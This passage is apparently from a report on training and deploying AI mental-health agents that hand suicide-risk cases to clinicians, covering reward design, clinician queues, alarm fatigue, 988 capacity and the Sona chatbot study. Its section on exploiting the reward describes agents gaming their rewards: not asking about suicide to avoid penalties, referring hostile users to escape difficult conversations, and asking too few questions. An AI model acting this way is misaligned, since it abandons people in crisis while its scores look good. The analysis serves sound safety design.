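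Patients in the algorithm's group reported how they were doing each day in short automated calls. In the protocol, published under the same title, Piette, Krein and colleagues (2016) planned to use step counts as the reward because they objectively measure what the therapy is meant to improve. In the trial, the reward also included how much pain interfered with the patient's life, according to Healio's *For chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard* (2022). The algorithm was a contextual bandit, which predicts the reward from each option for a patient in a given condition and learns from other patients as well, but does not plan several weeks ahead.

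After three months, patients in the algorithm's group were doing at least as well as the others. After six months, 37% of the algorithm's group had a clinically meaningful reduction in disability, compared with 19% of the comparison group. Neuroscience News reports that 82% of the algorithm's group completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% of the comparison group. The algorithm's mix of sessions used about 30% of the therapist time that weekly 45-minute calls would have needed.

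This is an impressive result, but the trial compared two whole programmes, so it can't isolate the algorithm's effect. The daily calls may have helped by themselves, and people may find a programme with shorter sessions easier to finish. A simple rule that shortened the calls as patients improved might have worked as well. Mistakes were also much less dangerous and easier to correct than in crisis detection. The protocol excluded people who were suicidal, psychotic or severely depressed, and if the algorithm gave someone too little therapy one week, the next week's reports could reveal it, whereas an agent that misses a crisis may never receive feedback that shows the mistake.

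*An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) used the same approach with 228 emergency department patients who had recently misused opioid painkillers. Each week, the algorithm chose between two kinds of automated call and a 20-minute call from a counsellor. Its share of counsellor calls fell from 33.5% in the first five weeks to 16.4% after 125 weeks, while patients' reported risk improved. The analysis had no comparison group, so the algorithm may not have caused all the improvement.

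The algorithm chose an automated call whenever it predicted the same risk with or without the counsellor. This gives almost no weight to the counsellor's time, because even a tiny predicted benefit justifies a live call. The reward was also based entirely on patients' reports of their own opioid use. If one kind of session had made people less willing to admit misuse, the algorithm would have counted that session as a success. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a reward based on disclosed suicidal thoughts would have the same weakness.

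### A penalty, a limit or a rule

With a fixed penalty for misses, like the 20 points above, the miss rate can still vary. If crises become harder to recognise, the agent will miss more of them, but the reward function will not change. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes an emotional support agent that, in high-risk states, loses a fixed amount of reward for any action other than a safety action. The paper's analysis assumes a policy that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher expected reward, so the penalty makes a miss less likely without ruling it out. With a single alternative and a standard setting for the randomness (a temperature of 1), the agent chooses the safety action with a probability of 95% if its expected reward is 3 points higher, and 99.3% if it is 5 points higher.

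A designer who doesn't want to name a price can instead set a limit on the miss rate, such as 5% of crises, and have the agent make as few referrals as it can within that limit. Training then minimizes

referrals + μ × (misses − allowed misses),

where μ is a Lagrange multiplier. The training procedure raises μ while the agent misses too many crises and lowers it when the agent is comfortably within the limit. μ therefore ends up as the number of referrals that the agent will make to avoid one more miss, which is a price, even though nobody chose it.

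The value of μ can be surprisingly high. In the earlier example, a limit that cut the miss rate from 5% to 1% would imply a μ of about 350. The antibiotic study shows the same effect in real data. One of its methods searches for the most effective policy under a cap on broad-spectrum drugs. A policy that used these drugs for 33.1% of infections had an ineffective prescription rate of 8.9%, compared with 10.9% for a policy that used them for 0.8%. That is about 16 more broad-spectrum prescriptions for each ineffective prescription avoided.

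A clinical board can discuss a limit on missed crises more easily than the penalty μ, but it should still ask what value μ reached in training. If a new group of users writes more guardedly, μ will rise without anyone deciding to raise it. If detection alone cannot meet the limit, μ will keep rising until the agent refers everybody. Training can enforce the limit only in simulations or reviewed conversations, because enforcing it requires knowing which crises the agent missed.

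The remaining option is a rule that the agent can't trade off against anything else. Under the pain trial's protocol, if a patient's activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row, the system would recommend two hour-long sessions regardless of the algorithm's choice. A mental-health service could call a clinician whenever someone says they have a plan and the means to carry it out. People can read and test such a rule, and training won't change it.

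But a rule can act only on what is in the conversation. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, point out that a filter on an agent's output can't catch a failure to ask the questions that would uncover a hidden crisis, because the agent has written nothing harmful. If the rule is also on during training, and the agent isn't penalized for missing the obvious crises the rule catches, the agent has no reason to learn to escalate them itself. It seems better to train the agent without the rule and add it for live use.

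### How an agent can exploit the reward

Penalizing a miss only when the transcript shows that the person was at risk can teach the agent not to ask about suicide. This design is attractive because a reviewer can check a transcript but not a state of mind. In the example with a 4% probability of crisis, asking first then incurs a penalty of 0.05 for the question and 0.08 for the referrals, a total of 0.13. If nobody mentions suicide unprompted, never asking incurs no penalty. The agent's score therefore improves when it stops asking, while the true average loss to users rises from 0.29 to 0.80.

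A simulator can avoid this because it has a record of whether the simulated patient is in crisis and can penalise a missed crisis either way. But that penalty may not be enough. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical language model on simulated patients in three general-medicine tasks. The agent could request findings, each for a small penalty, before committing to an action, and the simulator scored that action against the patient's true condition. When the reward depended on the outcome alone, the agent often shifted towards asking one question and then committing. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, the best possible policy requested four findings before choosing emergency treatment, while the trained agent stopped after one.

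Murphy and Saenz then added a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. In the diagnostic task, this improved results across three training runs and avoided the collapse on high-risk cases, although the test set contained only two such cases. The reward needs tuning, because the agent asks too many questions if it is too large. Rewarding a reduction in uncertainty is still safer than rewarding each question, because an agent that received 0.10 for every question and a penalty of only 0.05 could keep increasing its total reward by asking more.

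Fine-tuning can also harm an agent that already works well. When they started from a model that had learned careful questioning from examples, reinforcement learning raised its average reward by making it ask fewer questions, but its performance on high-risk cases got worse.

Many of these agents learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which can make this problem worse. GRPO generates several responses to the same case and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the example, responses that include a question score slightly lower in the 96% of cases that are not crises and far higher in the other 4%, so asking scores higher on average. But the original version of GRPO also divides the differences within each group by the group's standard deviation, so a group whose scores differ by 0.05 influences the agent about as much as one whose scores differ by 19.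 The many small losses from asking then outweigh the few large gains, and the 20 to 1 ratio has almost no effect.

*Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the version with this division. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) leaves it out. *MedGuardBench* (2026), which trains models to flag unsafe medical answers, divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which preserves the ratio between large and small errors. A team that has agreed on a cost ratio should check which version its software uses.

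An agent can also use referrals to get out of difficult conversations. Suppose the reward includes a score for the quality of each reply, and replies to a very distressed or hostile person average −0.05. With 40 replies to go, the expected total is −2. A referral carries a penalty of 1 and ends the conversation, so the agent gets a higher reward by referring this person even if there is no chance of a crisis. The agent then drops the people who are hardest to talk to, which looks like caution.

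The opposite happens if the agent earns points for each reply. If each reply earns 0.1 points and the conversation would otherwise last another 30 replies, a referral that ends it forfeits 3 points on top of the usual 1-point deduction. The threshold for a referral rises from 5% to 20%, even though the penalty for a miss is unchanged. A reward for time spent in the app would have the same effect. A designer can remove both incentives by making the total for reply quality independent of when the conversation ends. In their multi-turn experiment, Baldo and colleagues average the scores instead of adding them up. This removes most of the gain from a longer conversation, but an agent whose later replies are likely to score low can still protect its average by ending the conversation early.

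An agent can hold long conversations without exploiting its reward. The psychiatric intake agent that Schmidgall and colleagues trained at Google DeepMind took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the same model before training. Psychiatrists who read the transcripts preferred the longer interviews in 77% of matched pairs, and in a separate automated test the trained agent underestimated the urgency of acute risks less than half as often. But the patients in the interviews were psychiatrists playing a role. A real person in distress may not stay for 60 turns, and each extra turn gives them another chance to leave.

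### What published counselling agents reward

The rewards used to train several counselling agents from 2025 and 2026 include no term for escalation. Empathy-R1, which answers long posts from people seeking help, earns one point for laying out its reasoning in the right format and another if a separate model rates its answer as similar enough in meaning to the post. Neither point depends on recognising risk or suggesting human help. The reward may discourage referrals, because Yao and colleagues trained the rating model to give low scores to generic sentences that appear often in their data. A standard suggestion to call a helpline could easily be one of those sentences.

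*Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) rewards text quality and the correct prediction of the therapist's emotional stance. *DeepSAGE* (2026) trains an agent to follow the stages of CBT, but the agent's list of possible actions contains no crisis intervention, so no penalty can teach it to choose one. *DeepSAGE* also tested the agent on high-risk messages and then recommended adding escalation to human support and referral to crisis resources.

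Baldo and colleagues, who work at the digital health company Sword Health, give the most detailed account of what happens when a counselling agent optimizes for approval. Their main reward comes from a model that predicts which replies clinical psychologists prefer. When they trained on this alone, the reward kept rising, but the agent's score on an outside counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 out of 6 and then fell to 3.39. About 60% of its replies eventually started with "Okay". To fix this, they had another language model review samples of the agent's replies every five training steps and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. Each penalty that applies to a reply lowers its reward by 0.5 points. With these penalties, the agent's final benchmark score was 3.84.

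The language model wrote 20 penalties in the main counselling run, 13 in a run with multi-turn conversations and 15 in a run with a retrained reward model. None of them concerns suicide risk or referral. Most target style, such as overlong explanations and empty praise, and some could discourage helpful replies during a crisis. One penalizes any reply that asks two or more distinct questions, which would include asking about suicidal thoughts and a plan in the same message. Another penalizes telling people exactly when, where and how to use a technique, which is close to what a good safety plan does. Teams using this method for a live service should test whether such penalties apply to replies that a crisis clinician would want.

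The method would also be poor at finding missed crises. Each sample covers 16 conversations, and a new penalty needs evidence from at least two of them. If 0.5% of the training conversations involved a crisis, as in the earlier example, the chance that any of the roughly 40 samples in a run included at least two such conversations would be only about one in nine. Even then, the language model would have to detect that the agent had failed to ask a question.

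Two of the agents do have a reward term for crises. One is the emotional support agent with the fixed penalty for ignoring high risk. The other is *MOCC-R1* (2026), in which a judge model first classifies a conversation as needing no action, a safety assessment or immediate support, using criteria adapted from the Columbia scale. A reply then earns the rest of the reward only if it passes the safety check. This structure is sensible because it distinguishes asking about risk from responding to an emergency. But a reply that fails the check loses only what it would otherwise have earned, so the penalty for missing a crisis depends on how good the rest of the reply was.

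Both of these terms concern what the agent says next. Neither includes a penalty for using a clinician's time, which the agent would need to weigh before calling one. MedGuardBench comes closer to weighing both errors, with its largest penalty for missing an unsafe case and a smaller one for a false flag. Its model flags text and does not hold a conversation, but its results reflect the weighting. Training with this reward caught the largest share of unsafe cases, while another training method had the highest overall accuracy.

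## What should happen when clinicians cannot see everyone who is flagged?

A service's clinicians can handle only a limited number of escalated cases in a given time. When referrals exceed this capacity, some people have to wait or go without. A fixed penalty for each referral stops an agent from referring everybody, but the agent still refers as readily to a clinician with twelve people waiting as to one with nobody waiting.

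### A fixed number of reviews

The system in the earlier example flagged 3,460 people in 100,000 conversations, and 475 of them were in crisis. Suppose the conversations take place over a week, and the service has one clinician on duty around the clock who spends ten minutes on each case. That allows about 1,000 reviews, so about 2,460 flagged people would not get a review.

If the clinician takes cases as they come and skips the rest, the 1,000 reviews will include about 137 of the 475 crises. The detector still has a sensitivity of 95%, but the service reaches only 27% of the 500 people in crisis.

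The clinician could instead review the 1,000 people with the highest risk scores. The gain depends on how well the scores separate people within the flagged group. For illustration, assume that the scores of people in crisis and of everyone else follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give a sensitivity of 95% at a specificity of 97%. (The same curves give 98.8% sensitivity at 90% specificity, close to the example's second setting.)

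| Reviews available | Crises reached, first come | Crises reached, highest risk first | Chance of crisis in the last case reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69 | 355 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 137 | 421 | 6.8% |
| 2,000 | 275 | 457 | 2.0% |
| 3,460 | 475 | 475 | 0.8% |

With 1,000 reviews, ranking triples the number of crises reached. It also makes the service much less sensitive to staffing, since halving the number of reviews means reaching 66 fewer crises out of 421.

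Each quota implies how bad a missed crisis is compared with a review, and this ratio can be calculated from the last column. Stopping at a 6.8% chance of crisis implies that a missed crisis is about 15 times as bad as a review. The ratio is below 4 to 1 with 500 reviews and about 50 to 1 with 2,000. A service that considers a missed crisis 20 times as bad as a review would want to review everyone with a chance above 5%, which is about 1,190 people here. It is therefore slightly short of staff with 1,000 reviews, and with 2,000 it would be reviewing cases that it does not consider worth reviewing.

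Real rankings are often much less accurate than the ones these bell curves produce. When Coley and colleagues tested their model on later visits, the top 1% of risk scores included 15% of the visits followed by suicide within 90 days, the top 5% included 39%, and the top 25% included 72%. The first 1% of visits adds 15 percentage points of sensitivity, while each further 1% between the top 5% and the top 25% adds about 1.6 on average. Predicting a death within three months from medical records is harder than recognising a present crisis from someone's own words, so a chat service should do better than Coley and colleagues' model, though perhaps not as well as the table shows.

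*Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* (Kline-Simon, Sterling and colleagues, 2020) calculated how many alerts a similar model would produce at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 4.3 million members. With a cut-off at the top 5% of scores, clinicians would get a median of 162 alerts a day. These alerts would cover 41% of suicide attempts in the following 90 days, and 6.4% of the alerts would be correct. A cut-off at the top 1% would produce 14 alerts a day, and a cut-off at the top 0.5% would produce 4.

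Most of these alerts were for patients who kept coming back. When Kline-Simon and colleagues counted only each patient's first visit, the median at the top 5% fell from 162 alerts a day to 2. Merging repeat alerts could therefore save more time than raising the threshold. But ignoring every alert after the first would be dangerous, because a patient's risk can rise between visits. A safer rule would send a new alert whenever the estimated risk has risen appreciably since the last review.

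### Leaving some time unbooked

The service cannot rank everyone who writes in a week until the week ends, and people in crisis cannot wait that long. It can get nearly the same result by turning the quota into a threshold and escalating everyone above it as they arrive. In the example, a threshold of 6.8% produces 1,000 cases in an average week.

This would fill the clinician's time completely, which is a mistake. Cases arrive in bunches, and a clinician with no spare time never catches up after a busy hour. In the simplest model of a queue, where arrivals and review times both vary randomly, the average wait is

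average wait = average review time × ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the clinician's time that is booked. The wait rises steeply as ρ approaches 100%:

| Threshold | Cases per week | Crises among them | Average wait for a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 1,000 | 421 | Grows without limit |
| 7.5% | 950 | 417 | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 10.4% | 800 | 404 | 40 minutes |
| 27% | 500 | 355 | 10 minutes |

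Raising the threshold from 7.5% to 10.4% misses 13 people in crisis, but the other 404 wait 40 minutes instead of more than three hours. That is probably a good trade, since many people will have closed the app by then. The case for missing another 49 people to shorten the wait by a further half hour is much less clear.

### A price that rises with the queue

A fixed escalation threshold leaves clinicians idle in quiet hours and swamps them in busy ones. *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, by Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, describes a system whose threshold depends on how many cases are already waiting. In each round, a question may arrive. A language model answers it with some level of confidence, and the system either returns that answer or queues the question for human experts. The system incurs separate penalties for each wrong answer it returns, each question it sends to the experts, and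 each round a question spends in the queue.

A question sent to the experts has to wait its turn, and it can make later questions wait longer as well. The marginal cost of a deferral includes both delays:

M(b) = review cost + expected increase in all future costs from adding one more case,

where b is the number of cases already in the queue. The best policy is to defer only if the expected error cost exceeds M(b).

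Suppose a mental-health agent has an error penalty of 20 and the clinician resolves every crisis. If the probability of a crisis is p, the expected penalty for carrying on without a referral is 20 × p. The agent should refer when this exceeds M(b), so the threshold for p is M(b) / 20. That threshold is 5% when M is 1 and 20% when M is 4. A fixed referral penalty is the special case where M never changes.

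If the clinician finishes exactly one case per round and nobody else arrives, a new case with b people ahead of it waits b rounds, so M(b) is the review cost plus b times the holding cost. With a review cost of 1 and a holding cost of 0.25, M is 1 when nobody is waiting, 2 when four people are waiting and 4 when twelve are. If more people arrive before the queue clears, the new case delays them too, so M is higher. Saketos and colleagues calculate M by working backwards from the final round and prove that it never falls as the queue gets longer.

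Their system learns how accurate the language model is from the experts' reviews. Until it has enough evidence, it assumes an accuracy near the low end of what is plausible, so it defers to the experts more often at first.

The main experiments used questions from school mathematics, harder mathematics and medical exams, not crisis chats. Small Qwen language models answered each question 20 times, and the share of matching answers was used as the confidence level. A question arrived in every round, but the experts finished one in only 35% of rounds, and the queue could hold eight.

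Taking the queue into account made a large difference. Saketos and colleagues compared their best method with a version that replaced M(b) with the review cost alone, so it ignored the queue unless the queue was full. Over 100,000 medical questions, the version that ignored the queue fell short of the best possible policy by the equivalent of 5,248 wrong answers, compared with 40 for the version that used M(b). In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the two methods that ignored the queue fell short by 24 to 450 times as much as the method that used M(b). In the ninth, the model got 95% of the school mathematics right, so the queue was almost always empty.

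Trusting a model's confidence also proved risky on the medical questions. Even when all 20 of its answers matched, the larger Qwen3 model was wrong 21% of the time. Across the two Qwen3 models, a version that took the confidence levels at face value had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best method on these questions.

In a separate simulation, Saketos and colleagues varied the experts' speed. When the experts could finish a case in every round, the system deferred answers that had more than a 12.5% chance of being wrong. When they could finish one in only a fifth of rounds, the cut-off averaged 73%. With experts who finished a case in half of the rounds, raising the holding cost (the penalty for keeping a case waiting) from 0.005 to 0.5 lowered the share of deferred questions from 50% to 23% and overall accuracy from 91% to 81%. A service that adopts this method therefore has to set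 the holding cost as carefully as the penalty for a miss.

These results are good evidence that a system should account for its queue, but a crisis service could not expect gains of the same size. The simulated experts were always right, and a mathematics question does not get worse or leave the queue while it waits. The model also assigns the same holding cost to every case, but waiting mostly harms people who really are in crisis. One way to include that harm is through e, the share of crises that a handoff resolves. If an hour's wait cuts e from 80% to 40%, the threshold doubles, even before counting the delay for other people.

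### Sharing cases among several clinicians

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) took an earlier approach to limited capacity in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. They work at Feedzai, a financial fraud detection company where teams of analysts review suspicious transactions. They point out that a system that sends each case to the best judge will send every case to one person if that person is better than everyone else and the model.

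The method uses a classifier to estimate the probability of fraud and a second model to estimate how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. An optimizer then assigns a set of cases together to minimize the total cost of errors without exceeding any analyst's workload limit. The second model needs only one analyst's verdict on each past case, which is all most organisations have.

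Assigning cases together, rather than one at a time as they arrive, can increase the number of crises recognised. Suppose two clinicians each have time for one more case. The first recognises 90% of crises in anyone, while the second recognises 80% in adults but only 40% in teenagers. An adult with a 30% chance of being in crisis arrives just before a teenager with a 20% chance. If the adult goes to the first clinician and the teenager to the second, the expected number of crises recognised is 0.27 + 0.08 = 0.35. Swapping them raises it to 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.42.

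In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. This is weaker evidence than a trial with real analysts would provide. The method also assigns cases in batches, so a crisis service would have to let a few accumulate first. Cerebral's detector posted new cases every ten minutes, which might be often enough.

Alves and colleagues set the workload limits when the system is in use, not during training, so a manager can change them when somebody is ill without retraining anything. They also argue against Mozannar and Sontag's recommendation to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. A jointly trained classifier can perform badly on the cases it would normally hand over, which it has to handle itself if no human is available. This is a serious concern for a mental-health agent, which should be trained on conversations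 with people in severe crisis even if the service plans to hand all of those conversations to a clinician.

### Clinicians' attention is limited too

Even a service with plenty of staff can send them too many alerts. People who receive many alerts, especially false ones, tend to stop responding to them, which is called alarm fatigue. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), clinicians override more than 90% of medication alerts in some systems, and dismissing them can become a habit that leads them to overlook correct alerts.

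Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested explanations for this with the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians had received almost 1.3 million reminders about matters such as vaccinations and cancer screening. For each additional reminder per visit, they were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

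The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and clinicians did not become less responsive to new reminders over time. The second finding is some evidence against the idea that people get used to alerts, although only six new reminders had enough data for the test. The results suggest that a service should reduce the number of alerts per case, especially repeats, before considering how long its staff have used the system. The study did not randomly assign the number of alerts each clinician received, so other differences between clinicians could explain part of the result.

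The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. It lists proposed remedies, including separate tiers for urgent and minor alerts, requiring clinicians to give a written reason for overriding a serious alert, and software that learns which alerts each clinician ignores and stops showing them. The last remedy would be a bad choice for crisis detection because it would hide the cases a clinician tends to overlook.

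All of this evidence comes from medication alerts and routine reminders, and people may respond differently to a message from someone who might be suicidal. But even a modest drop in recognition from extra false alarms would matter. In the ranking example, 42% of the top 1,000 cases were true crises, and a clinician who recognises 90% of these finds 379. Even with unlimited time, reviewing all 3,460 flagged cases, of which 14% are true crises, would find fewer crises if the extra false alarms pushed the clinician's recognition rate below 80%.

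### Should help depend on the hour?

If the threshold for escalation rises as the queue grows, someone with a 12% chance of being in crisis gets a clinician at three in the afternoon, when nobody is waiting and the threshold is 5%, but not late at night, when twelve people are waiting and the threshold is 20%. Their need is the same at both times, and they have no way of knowing that a clinician would have seen them if they had written earlier.

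A fixed threshold would not remove this unfairness. At the busy hour it would add the person to a long queue, where they might give up before anyone reached them, and it would make people at higher risk wait longer. The better criticism is that the method takes the number of clinicians as given and conceals the shortage. In the simulation with experts of varying speed, overall accuracy was 89% when the experts could finish a case in half of the rounds and 77% when they could finish one in only a fifth, but the average queue was 0.74 cases both times. The system kept the queue short by deferring less, so a manager who watched only the queue would not have noticed the drop in accuracy.

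A service can use M to expose the shortage instead. If M averages 4 and a review costs 1, congestion adds an average of 3 to the cost of a referral, through that person's wait and the effect on people who arrive later, which is a strong argument for hiring another clinician. Managers should therefore track M, or the threshold it implies, as closely as waiting times.

Some evidence suggests that more staff would save lives. HealthDay's *Launch of 988 Lifeline Tied to Drop in Suicides* (2026) reports that 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide between July 2022, when the American crisis line 988 launched, and the end of 2024. This was 11% fewer than expected from earlier trends. Deaths were 18.2% below the expected number in the ten states where answered calls grew most, and 10.6% below it in the ten where they grew least. WTOP News' *988 hotline’s launch is linked to thousands of fewer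 suicide deaths* (2026) reports that the researchers found no similar change in England, which had no comparable line. The researchers could not establish that the line was the only cause. States that answered many more calls may also have improved other services.

Hiring takes months, and even a well-staffed service will have nights when more people are flagged than clinicians can see. The queue model is most dangerous when the queue is full, because M becomes infinite and the system can't defer anyone else to a clinician. If the queue holds eight people, a ninth gets no clinician even if they are almost certainly in crisis and the other eight probably are not.

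Ranking the queue by risk solves much of the problem. Suppose eight people with a 10% chance of being in crisis are waiting, and someone with a 60% chance arrives. At ten minutes per case, the new person would wait 80 minutes at the back. Moving them to the front saves an expected 48 minutes of waiting by people in crisis (60% of 80). It also delays each of the other eight by ten minutes, which adds an expected 8 minutes (10% of the combined 80). If the queue is full, the new person can take the place of whoever has the lowest risk. However, people at moderate risk could wait indefinitely as higher-risk people arrive, so their priority should rise over time.

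A service can also cap the threshold at, say, 20%, so that everyone above 20% gets a clinician however busy the service is. In the bell-curve example, about 575 people a week are above that level, so a service with capacity for 1,000 reviews could see them all in an average week, though it would still need someone on call for the worst hours. Seeing everyone above 5% would require about 1,190 reviews, which is more than this service can do. The cap is useful partly because the service has to do this calculation before a busy night.

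People below the threshold still need a response. The agent can ask direct questions, help with a safety plan, or offer a crisis line and stay in the conversation while the person tries it. If this fallback resolves a share f of crises by itself, a clinician adds only e − f, and the threshold becomes

p > M(b) / (20 × (e − f)).

With an M of 1 and a clinician who resolves 80% of crises, the threshold is 6.25% if the fallback resolves none and 8.3% if it resolves 20%. A better fallback therefore justifies fewer referrals and frees clinicians to see other people. But a service that overestimates f, the share of crises the fallback resolves, will leave people without help they need. This mistake is especially easy to make when the fallback depends on another organisation answering the phone.

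### Crisis lines have queues as well

For most general-purpose chatbots in the United States, that organisation is 988. The most detailed figures come from GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress. In September 2025, counsellors answered about 90% of calls, up from 83% when the line launched. People who text or use the web chat have had a less predictable experience:

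| | Share answered, range of monthly figures | Average time to answer, range of monthly figures |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | About 83% at launch, 90% in September 2025 | 31 to 39 seconds |
| Texts | 82% to 100% | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes |
| Chats | 70% to 99% | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |

Someone already typing to a chatbot may well prefer to text, so the less predictable channels, text and chat, could matter most here. Some contacts go unanswered because people change their minds or lose their connection, but the lower answer rates also coincided with heavy demand. Officials attributed the low rates for texts and chats in June and July 2024 to a surge in volume, and those in the summer of 2025 partly to longer conversations, which keep counsellors from taking new ones.

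If a local centre in the network does not answer a call within two minutes, or a text or chat within five, the system sends the person to a national backup centre. Counsellors there know less about local services, but the person does reach someone. The national backup centres work only in English, so the Spanish-language service has no backup and people can wait in its queue indefinitely. An agent that offers the number to a Spanish speaker should therefore assume a lower f at busy times.

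Call answer rates also varied by state, from 57% to 100% in September 2025, and some states do not offer local text and chat services around the clock. In Georgia, performance fell sharply after the company running the state's crisis lines dropped the subcontractor that managed their staffing. KFF Health News' *When Suicidal Calls Come In, Who Answers?* reports that callers abandoned 18% of calls, while the state's contract allowed 3%. The state then lowered the rate by no longer counting calls as abandoned if the caller hung up within 30 seconds or the call went to a backup centre. The new definition is defensible, because a backup centre can still help the caller, but it makes the figures before and after the change hard to compare.

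Users' reports are also mixed. In a poll by the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI, 2026), 65% of people who had contacted 988 said it was easy to get connected to a person, and 56% said it was easy to reach someone without a long wait. By contrast, GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* reports that groups representing users said service had stayed consistent during the 2025 fiscal year, even though contacts rose by 23%.

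KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that calls, texts and chats in March 2026 were up 15% from a year earlier and nearly 50% from two years earlier. The administration asked Congress to keep federal funding stable at $534.6 million for fiscal year 2027, when it expects 11 million contacts. The suicide study's researchers cite an estimate that existing funding is too low to meet demand in nearly half of the states.

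The 988 line gets eleven million contacts a year, or about 210,000 a week. OpenAI's estimate of how often users show signs of suicidal planning or intent implied that about 1.5 million people worldwide did so each week. If a fifth of them were American and a third of those contacted 988 because ChatGPT suggested it, the line would get another 100,000 contacts a week, almost half as many again. Both fractions are guesses, and the second is probably far too high, since few people seem to use the numbers that chatbots give them. But a developer that made such referrals more persuasive could overload the line without changing its own threshold. It would make sense for the developer to warn the line before launching such a change, and to have the agent stay with the person until a counsellor answers.

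## What happened when chat services routed people to humans?

Even a service with enough clinicians and no queue can fail to help someone who doesn't pick up the phone. In 2026, Glasner and colleagues counted how often this happened with the wellbeing chatbot Sona, following two groups of American adults from the first alert to the clinician's assessment. The researchers work for Sona's developer. They recruited participants through two websites where people join studies for pay, so many had probably not sought help.

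### How Sona passed people to clinicians

In the first phase, in April, everyone filled in the PHQ-9 in the app. Sona showed the questionnaire only between 8 am and 7:30 pm Eastern time on weekdays, when clinicians were on duty. If someone answered above 0 on item 9, they saw a message saying that a team member would be in touch and listing 24-hour crisis numbers. At the same time, an alert appeared in the clinicians' Slack channel. The first clinician to take the case marked it with an eyes emoji to let colleagues know, then phoned the person.

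On the call, the clinician asked the ASQ questions. A yes to any of them led to a fuller safety assessment and, where it seemed useful, a safety plan. If nobody answered the phone, the clinician emailed a list of resources and called up to three more times over the next three days.

For the second phase, in July, the team recruited only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. Clinicians worked around the clock on weekdays and could text as well as phone. The team also added the classifier described earlier, which read each conversation after it had ended. It could consult summaries of older conversations but needed evidence in the current one to raise an alert. On an outside set of test dialogues, it flagged all 58 that contained active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of 309 that contained no sign of crisis. These figures exclude dialogues with weaker warning signs, which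 are harder to classify.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| Alerts | 81 | 284 |
| People who triggered an alert | 81 (13%) | 172 (26%) |
| People whom clinicians reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| People who completed the ASQ with a clinician | 22 | 53 |
| Median time from alert to first attempt | 5.4 minutes | 7 minutes |

The clinicians acted quickly, making their first attempt after about 11 minutes on average in both phases and in under an hour at the longest. In phase 2, though, the team could calculate the time for only 91 of the 284 alerts. For conversations, timing also began late, because the classifier ran only after the person had stopped talking to Sona.

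In phase 2, 16% of the conversation alerts came at the weekend, when no clinician was on duty, compared with 1.3% of the questionnaire alerts. A service can schedule questionnaires for clinicians' working hours, but people may mention suicide in conversation at any time, so a service that relies on conversations to find people in crisis needs cover at all hours.

### Most people did not answer

Texting probably explains some of the improvement from 31% to 42%, since 28 of the 98 successful contacts in phase 2 came by text. But the two groups differed, and many people in phase 2 triggered several alerts, which gave clinicians several chances to reach them. In phase 1, 56 people got an email after not answering the phone, and only two replied.

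Most of the people who did not answer the clinicians kept using the chatbot, Sona. In phase 1, 48 of the 56 talked to it again after the alert, typically six times. In phase 2, 55 of the 99 talked to it again.

Some of them may have been avoiding the call, as Glasner and colleagues acknowledge. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Crisis hotlines are getting wiped out* (2025), one attraction of AI is that it won't send the police to your home. Someone who chose a chatbot for that reason has little reason to answer a call from an unknown number minutes after mentioning that they wanted to die. Sona also told participants before the screening that a worrying answer could lead to a call. This was honest, but it may have led some people to hide their thoughts, and the reach rate doesn't include them.

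### From 284 alerts to one emergency

The 284 alerts in phase 2 led to 98 successful contacts and 71 completed assessments; some people were assessed twice. Three-quarters of the alerts ended without an assessment. Of the 71 assessments, 30 were negative, meaning the person answered no to all four main ASQ questions, 40 were positive but not acute, and one was acute. The clinicians then carried out 24 fuller safety assessments and helped 15 people write safety plans.

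Some of the negative results may not be false alarms. Item 9 of the PHQ-9 covers thoughts of being better off dead, and one of the ASQ questions is almost the same. Yet in phase 1, 15 of the 22 people who had just reported such thoughts or thoughts of self-harm on a screen answered no to every question from a clinician. A few may have meant self-harm, or tapped the wrong answer, but it seems at least as likely that people report things on a questionnaire that they won't tell a stranger on the phone. If so, a clinician's assessment after a cold call is a poor standard for judging whether an alert was right.

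A positive result is ambiguous too. Two of the seven people who screened positive in phase 1 did so because of a past suicide attempt and had no current suicidal thoughts.

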